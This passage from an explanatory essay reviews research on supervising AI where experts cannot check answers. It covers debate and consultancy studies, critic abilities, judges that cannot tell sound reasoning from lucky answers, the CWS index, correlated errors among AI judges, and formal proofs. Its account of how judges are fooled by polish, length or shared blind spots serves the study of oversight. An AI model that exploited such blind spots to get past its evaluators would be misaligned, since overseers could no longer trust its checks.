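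In both groups, research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. In their notes, participants often said they agreed with the answer because they had found nothing to contradict it. One who had struggled with a legal question reported having "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

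Some increase in confidence would be reasonable, because finding no error is evidence that the answer is right if a careful search would probably have exposed one. The participants' mistake may have been to overestimate how likely a non-expert was to find and recognise the relevant rule in 20 minutes. Only ten people did the task without AI assistance, too few to show how much of the effect came from seeing GPT-4's answer first. Whatever the cause, extra time and web access did not make up for the participants' lack of skill.

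### Debate with people who start out wrong

Neither experiment tested a full debate, but *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) did. It found that judges were more accurate with skilled human debaters than with the weak AI models of the time. But those judges had no strong opinion beforehand, whereas real overseers usually do, if only because they expect a capable AI to be right.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments that produced 507 human judgments on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. The researchers selected participants so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. Participants chose between two statements, read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

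In the debate group, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. In a separate group that questioned a single consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate, unlike consultancy, corrects people's judgments.

The improvement is less impressive than it looks. The debate group started below 50%, so random guessing would also have raised its score, to 50% on average. That accounts for more than half of the gain. The consultancy group started at about 50%, so guessing would have made little difference to its score. The percentages correspond to about 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group. With groups that small, 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing, and the nine-point gap between the groups' final scores could be chance.

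Non-experts were more often right when they were confident. Carro and colleagues pooled people who had read debates, including some who later discussed them in groups, and found that 61.3% of their judgments after the debate were right. Among judgments made with confidence of at least 75 out of 100, 74% were right. Majority votes by groups of participants were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it, although discussing the debate did not improve accuracy further. An overseer could use non-experts' confident verdicts and pass the rest to someone else, without needing every non-expert to judge as well as an expert.

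Debate had mixed effects on the AI judges in the study. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be chance. The larger models already knew most of the answers, so they hardly count as non-experts. A debate that gives equal space to a false claim can easily mislead a judge that was initially right. Carro and colleagues also tried telling models to hold false beliefs, but a model following that instruction may not respond to evidence the way a mistaken person would.

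The baseline also affects how much such results mean. Carro and colleagues' consultant argued for the wrong statement half the time, while GPT-4 in the freelancers' experiment gave its own answer and was right 75% of the time. An adviser that is usually right is much harder to improve on. Recchia and colleagues wrote in their 2026 paper that they knew of no published test with human judges and a leading model in which any oversight method had beaten such an adviser.

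### Producing, recognising and explaining

A critic can help a judge only with flaws that the critic can describe. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues separated three abilities that a model might have to different degrees. Applied to research plans, these are writing a sound plan, recognising a flawed one, and explaining the flaw. The differences between these abilities are known as the generation–discrimination–critique gap. If a model can recognise that the leaky plan is worse but can't point to the sentence about the test images, the judge has nothing to check and must rely on the model's verdict.

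Elasky and colleagues found that their stronger models solved 60% to 74% of the problems but correctly judged about 76% to 91% of answers when acting as verifiers. Part of this gap is automatic, because a verifier that accepted every answer from a model that solves 65% of problems would be right 65% of the time, and even a little ability to spot errors would raise that figure. This may be one reason the gap appeared in all five pairs and didn't predict which judges would benefit from a critic.

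Testing whether a judge can explain what is wrong with an answer requires a record of the answer's errors. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides such records for medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban. Experts checked long solutions and marked or described the errors. Models had made some of these errors naturally, and people or models had planted the others. The researchers then asked eight models from 2024 and 2025 whether each solution was correct and, if not, what was wrong. They used a version of Claude Sonnet to check whether a model's explanation matched the expert's.

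On graduate-level science questions adapted from GPQA, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at saying whether a solution was flawed, but worse at identifying the flaw. The best model identified the first error in 69% of flawed solutions. When OpenAI's o3 had the correct solution to compare with the flawed one, its description of the error matched the expert's 78.5% of the time. The margins of error overlap, but the difference suggests that some errors were hard to find only because the model lacked the correct solution. The remaining mismatches, about a fifth, can't all be counted as model errors, because people can disagree about where an argument first goes wrong.

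The scores for recognising flaws need the same caution as macro-F1. The best model's F1 on the science solutions was 0.80, but accepting every solution would have scored 0.67.

In the hardest task, arguments about computer programs reached the right verdict for the wrong reasons, such as correctly concluding that a program was faulty but blaming a line that worked. The best model identified what was wrong with the argument 40% of the time. Human annotators matched the reference explanation only 26% of the time, so some cases may be ambiguous. A critic can make the same kind of mistake by rejecting the leaky plan because of its learning rate rather than the leak, and a judge that rewards every correct verdict would still give it full marks.

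## What can a test show where no expert can check the answer?

Sandwiching experiments work only while some group of experts still knows more than the model, which is no longer a safe assumption in parts of theoretical physics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. The answers were numbers that are hard to guess, so grading didn't depend on a judge's opinion. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and programming tools, got 49 right.

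Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong because the specialists' own solutions contained subtle errors. They discovered this when they consulted the specialists, and once the specialists had corrected their solutions, all of those answers proved right.

Those errors were discovered because a strong model disagreed with the answer key. If Astra had made the same mistakes as the specialists, nobody would have had a reason to recheck the answers. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports a similar problem in leading physics benchmarks, where expert regrading exposed faulty evaluations.

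The specialists could at least redo the calculation. Testing is harder when no expert can recalculate or reliably assess the answer, and the tester has only the judge's verdict.

### Answers that look the same to the judge

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, sets out mathematically what such a verdict can depend on. A judge forms some internal impression P(s) of each input s, which Mahran calls a percept. Two inputs belong to the same class if they produce the same percept:

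s ≡ s′ when P(s) = P(s′)

Every input falls into exactly one class, so the classes form a partition. The judge computes its verdict from the percept P(s) by some rule g. If two inputs s and s′ are in the same class, then P(s) = P(s′), so g(P(s)) = g(P(s′)). The verdict therefore can't vary within a class, whatever the rule.

Mahran illustrates it with twenty worked solutions, but four are enough. Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 8. Two solutions end in 8, one with valid reasoning and one with flawed reasoning. Two others end in 3, one with flawed reasoning and one with valid reasoning but a slip in copying out the last line. A judge that reads only the final answer sorts them into two classes, those ending in 8 and those ending in 3.

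This judge gives full marks both to a model that always reasons correctly and to one that always reaches the right number by luck. A judge that also read the reasoning would give the first model full marks too. A score of 100% alone therefore doesn't show whether the judge was adequate or too coarse for the task. Harder problems don't help, because the judge still reads only the final number. Asking the judge about its blind spots doesn't help either, because whatever it reports about each solution is also based only on that number.

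Showing the judge both solutions at once might help, because the pair is a new input that the judge perceives separately from either solution alone. This fits the finding that judges often notice more when they compare answers side by side.

The proof is short because the theorem follows almost directly from Mahran's definition of perception. The definition includes word-for-word copying, so a language model that can quote the careful plan and the leaky plan counts as distinguishing them, even if it gives both an 8. The theorem allows that judge to give the two plans different verdicts but doesn't predict that it will. It is more useful to group answers by the verdicts a judge actually gives, as a test on minimal pairs does.

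Mahran acknowledges that the classes are also an idealisation. Real judges are noisy and separate answers by degrees. A judge with a d′ of 0.2 for some flaw can tell the two versions apart only slightly better than chance. If its errors were independent from one reading to the next, averaging 25 readings would raise d′ to 0.2 × √25, or 1. Averaging would not help if the two answers produced exactly the same percept. Mahran leaves open whether the results extend to graded perception.

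### Adding a second judge

A second judge reads only the reasoning and can't tell the two valid solutions apart, or the two flawed ones. The table shows both judges' verdicts on the four solutions. The fourth column shows the majority vote of a panel of two judges that read the answer and one that reads the reasoning.

| Solution | Reads the answer | Reads the reasoning | Majority of three | Accept only if all accept |
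|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, ends in 8 | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Flawed, ends in 8 | Accept | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| Valid, ends in 3 | Reject | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| Flawed, ends in 3 | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |

Each of the four solutions gets a different pair of verdicts from the two kinds of judge, so together the judges can tell all four apart. Mahran calls this combined partition the join. An extra judge refines the join only if it separates two inputs that every existing judge confuses, so running the same judge again adds nothing. Mahran cites *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* for evidence that juries made of repeated samples from one judge add little when their errors are correlated.

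The majority vote loses the gain because it matches the answer-reading judge on all four solutions, accepting the flawed solution that ends in 8 by two votes to one. Requiring every judge to accept would fix this example, but with noisy judges it also raises the false-alarm rate. If two judges each wrongly reject 10% of sound solutions, and their mistakes are unrelated, requiring both to accept means rejecting 19% of sound solutions. Keeping the verdicts separate preserves the information, but someone still has to decide which judge to believe when they disagree.

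### An index of expertise with no answer key

Psychologists met this problem in people long before AI judges existed, because nobody has an answer key for an instructor's grades or a magistrate's sentences. In 2003, Weiss and Shanteau proposed scoring experts on two things that a tester can measure without one. Experts should respond differently to different cases, and similarly when the same case comes round again. The Cochran–Weiss–Shanteau (CWS) index is the ratio of the two:

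CWS = discrimination / inconsistency

Suppose three judges each score three plans twice. Discrimination is the variance of the plans' average scores, multiplied by the number of repeats. Inconsistency is the variance between a plan's two scores, averaged over the plans.

| Judge | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Plan 3 | Discrimination | Inconsistency | CWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 4, 5 | 6, 7 | 8, 9 | 8 | 0.5 | 16 |
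| Erratic | 3, 6 | 5, 8 | 7, 10 | 8 | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| Flat | 6, 7 | 6, 7 | 6, 7 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009), in *Criteria for performance evaluation*, checked the index on tasks that do have right answers. They ranked 20 students at mental arithmetic and 12 golfers at putting, first by the index and then by accuracy. The two rankings correlated at 0.46 for arithmetic and 0.68 for putting, which is moderate support from small samples. For putting, closeness to the group's average correlated more strongly with accuracy, at 0.89, probably because all the golfers were aiming at the same visible target.

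Weiss and colleagues say a high ratio is necessary for expertise but not sufficient. For example, a judge that gives one point per 100 words scores plans of 400, 600 and 800 words as 4, 6 and 8 every time. Its discrimination is 8 and its inconsistency is zero, so its ratio is infinite even though it measures only length. Any judge that repeats its scores exactly gets an infinite ratio, unless it gives every plan the same score. Many AI judges repeat their scores almost exactly at temperature zero.

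The tester can fix this by rewording each plan before showing it again. Rewording at the same length would leave the length-based judge's ratio infinite, so the new versions must also vary in length and style. If the second versions of the three plans had 800, 600 and 400 words, this judge would average 6 on every plan and its ratio would fall to zero. The tester still needs someone to confirm that each new version describes the same plan, which can be difficult but doesn't require knowing whether the plan is any good.

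People can also score well by remembering their earlier answers. Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins (2009), in *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the risk in various weather scenarios. Flight experience did not predict scores on the index, and the three groups' scores did not differ significantly. The qualified pilots discriminated most, but the geography students were the most consistent. In a second study, with qualified pilots only, the researchers added a blocking task to make participants rely less on memory, and scores were related to flight experience. The second study changed the participants as well as the procedure, so it doesn't prove that memory caused the first result, but it is a good reason to disguise repeated items.

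The ratio also depends on the cases, because any competent judge gets a higher ratio on plans of very different quality than on plans of similar quality. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) demonstrates the same weakness in a measure of internal consistency, which also needs no labels. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, the measure moved from 0.01 to 0.68 when only the spread of the answers changed. On a real set of answers, it was 0.522 for Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts and 0.523 for error-free verdicts. A CWS ratio therefore means little by itself, but it can help compare judges that have scored the same reworded plans.

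### When AI judges agree with one another

Agreement among several AI judges is the cheapest substitute for expert labels. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. Three people and five AI judges scored each answer on three criteria. Only one criterion counted as objective: task quality, which covers whether the answer met requirements a rater can verify. The table shows the average correlations between pairs of raters.

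| Criterion | Two AI judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

If judges and people were measuring the same quality with independent errors, a judge's ratings of linguistic acceptability should correlate with a person's at about √(0.36 × 0.36), or 0.36. The actual correlation was 0.21, so the judges must share something that the people don't. On task quality, the expected correlation is 0.50 and the actual one is 0.42, which is about half the gap.

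Averaging more AI judges removes their individual errors but not the errors they share. Mukherjee and colleagues used the average of two people's ratings as a target and measured how closely AI judges and a third person matched it. On task quality, the average of two judges matched the target slightly better than the third person did. On hallucinations and linguistic acceptability, they estimate that no number of such judges would match it as well as the third person. The predicted gap for hallucinations is tiny, with a correlation of 0.43 for the judges and 0.44 for the person, so the claim is convincing only for linguistic acceptability.

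The raters were not domain experts, and these correlations can't show which side was right. The judges' shared opinion might reflect a blind spot or something the people missed. A small study of European Court of Human Rights cases, *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), has the same problem. Three AI judges agreed with one another far more than three human annotators did (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41 against 0.09), but their scores correlated only weakly with the annotators' average (0.16 to 0.33). The study takes this as evidence that the judges follow a pattern of their own. But when annotators agree that little, their average is mostly noise, and even a perfect judge's scores would correlate with it at only about 0.5.

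Agreement among AI judges doesn't verify a distinction by itself, because the judges may share the same error. Disagreement is more informative. If two judges give opposite verdicts on whether a proof is valid, at least one is wrong, so that proof is a good one for an expert to check. An expert who checks only the disagreements will still miss any errors that all the judges share.

### Testing a solution on related problems

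A solution that nobody can check may still help with problems whose answers are known. Son, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, turned this into a test. They show a model the hard problem and one proposed solution, then ask it to solve a related problem with a known answer. They repeat this many times, and the proposed solution's score is the share of attempts that succeed:

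score = correct attempts at related problems / all attempts

Mathematicians wrote 70 research-level problems, each with up to two easier variants. One problem asked for the number of structures called left cells, which is 11,504. A wrong solution got most of the way but counted a different kind of object and arrived at 170. The problem's variant also asks for the number of left cells, in a similar setting, so a model that imitated the wrong solution would probably count the wrong objects again.

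Each problem came with nine solutions written by models, four correct and five wrong, plus the mathematician's own. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b's top choice was correct 67.2% of the time when it judged the solutions directly and 76.3% of the time when it used the related problems instead. The area under the ROC curve rose from 0.714 to 0.796, equivalent to an increase in d′ from about 0.8 to 1.2. Both methods used 64 runs per solution, so the gain didn't come from extra attempts.

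With the larger Qwen3-235B, the top choice was correct 62.6% of the time by ordinary judging and 73.4% with the related problems, but the area under the curve rose only from 0.695 to 0.714. As an ordinary judge, the model gave above-average scores to 90% of the correct model-written solutions and 53% of the wrong ones. Using the related problems cut the share of wrong solutions with above-average scores to at most 14%, but also cut the share of correct ones to 52%.

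Son and colleagues examined 112 wrong solutions that scored above average when gpt-oss-120b judged them but below average under the new method. Eighty of them skipped steps that a reader would need to reconstruct the argument. A judge can be impressed by a polished outline even when it gives a solver little help.

The related problems have to be hard enough that a bad example hurts the model's performance, but easy enough that a good one helps. On easier contest problems, ordinary judging found a correct solution 93.5% of the time, compared with 85.6% for the new method. Son and colleagues also generated related problems automatically, which worked well, but models supplied the answers and labels for that experiment. They have not tested the method on open problems.

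The method can distinguish a solution whose approach works on other problems from one whose approach doesn't. It would probably miss a slip in the last line, since the approach would still be sound. Adapting the method to research plans would require care, because a researcher who followed the leaky plan on another set of images would also get an inflated test score. The related experiment would therefore favour the flawed plan unless it measured accuracy on images the researcher had never used.

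### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has a much stronger substitute for an expert's check. When a proof is written in Lean, a program can check it even if no human could follow the argument. Chandra and colleagues list important open problems that AI agents have recently solved, including the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI released that solution with a formal proof.

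Such a check finds even the smallest flaw in the logic, but it doesn't show whether the theorem is the intended one. Suppose a formal statement accidentally requires a number to be both even and odd. No such number exists, so any claim about "every such number" is true, and the program will accept a proof of it. An expert still has to compare the formal statement and its definitions, which are usually far shorter than the proof, with the original problem. The check also doesn't show whether a result is important or an explanation is clear.

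Pairs of sound and broken Lean proofs, like those Ulusan and colleagues made, could also supply labels for testing judges on mathematics that no expert can referee. The tester would show the judge both proofs in ordinary prose. The translation has to be faithful, because it might otherwise leave out a step. When Lean rejects a proof, that shows only that the argument fails, and the theorem may still be true.

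Tests can check code, and repeating an experiment on new data can check its result, but each covers only part of what an expert would judge. Research plans, medical advice and legal arguments have no equivalent check.

### Does resolution carry over to tasks nobody can check?

Developers test a judge on tasks with known answers, then use it on tasks whose answers are unknown. Whether this is reasonable depends on how similar the two kinds of task are.

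The benchmark figures from Norman and colleagues allow a rough test of whether skill on one benchmark carries over to another. Their 21 judges rank in very similar order by kappa on JudgeBench and RewardBench (rank correlation 0.89), where each pair has a designated better answer. Both rankings have a correlation of only about 0.51 with the ranking on MT-Bench, which records people's preferences. Some of this mismatch is noise, because the judges' MT-Bench scores are so close that small differences move a judge several places. Even so, the ability to spot correct answers seems to carry over well to similar tests and less well to matters of preference.

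A judge's ranking doesn't always carry over between similar tests. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) gave ten judges the same evidence on three fact-checking data sets, and no judge came first on all three. Among three Qwen models, the largest was the best on one set and the worst on another.

A judge's own gaps in knowledge can explain such reversals. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026), a leading model solved a programming task in only one of three attempts, and as a judge it praised a bug that also appeared in its own solutions. A smaller model solved the task in all three attempts and wasn't misled by the bug. Three attempts per task is very little data, but the mechanism is plausible. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that some tasks, such as Sudoku, are easier to check than to solve, while others take essentially the same knowledge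 to check as to solve. A judge's success on Sudoku is therefore poor evidence that it can judge tasks of the second kind.

Checkable tasks are also unrepresentative. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) compared 28 tasks and found that the harder people's preferences are to put into words, the fewer can be turned into verifiable checks. The correlation was 0.63, though part of it follows from how the study defined the two measures. Code, mathematics and law were among the easiest tasks by these measures, and peer review, the task closest to judging research plans, was among the hardest. Chandra and colleagues have a similar impression of physics. Their impression is that their agents calculate as well as world experts but, when asked to propose new problems, dwell on details that a physicist might find uninteresting. They have no measurements of this and say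 that other researchers may have had different experiences.

A checkable task can also be easier to judge. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) suggests that a judge is less likely to follow a misleading hint when it can run a decisive test than when it must weigh scattered evidence. To predict performance on uncheckable work, a tester should therefore hide the test results and the answer from the judge and use them only for scoring.

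*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) found that pooling a judge's accuracy over many tasks gave biased forecasts, because accuracy varied with task difficulty. A better experiment would be to plant one kind of flaw in problems of increasing difficulty, measure the judge's d′ on the easier ones, and use that to predict d′ on the harder ones before looking at their labels. If those predictions failed on problems with known answers, there would be little reason to trust them on problems no expert can check.

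The most direct evidence would come from questions that nobody can answer yet but somebody will answer later. A judge could assess proposed proofs of open conjectures, or plans for experiments that no one has run, and a tester would store the verdicts until a formal proof or a replication on new data showed whether they were right. The sample would lean towards questions that turned out to be answerable, but neither the judge nor the people who wrote the test would have had an answer key when the judge gave its verdicts.
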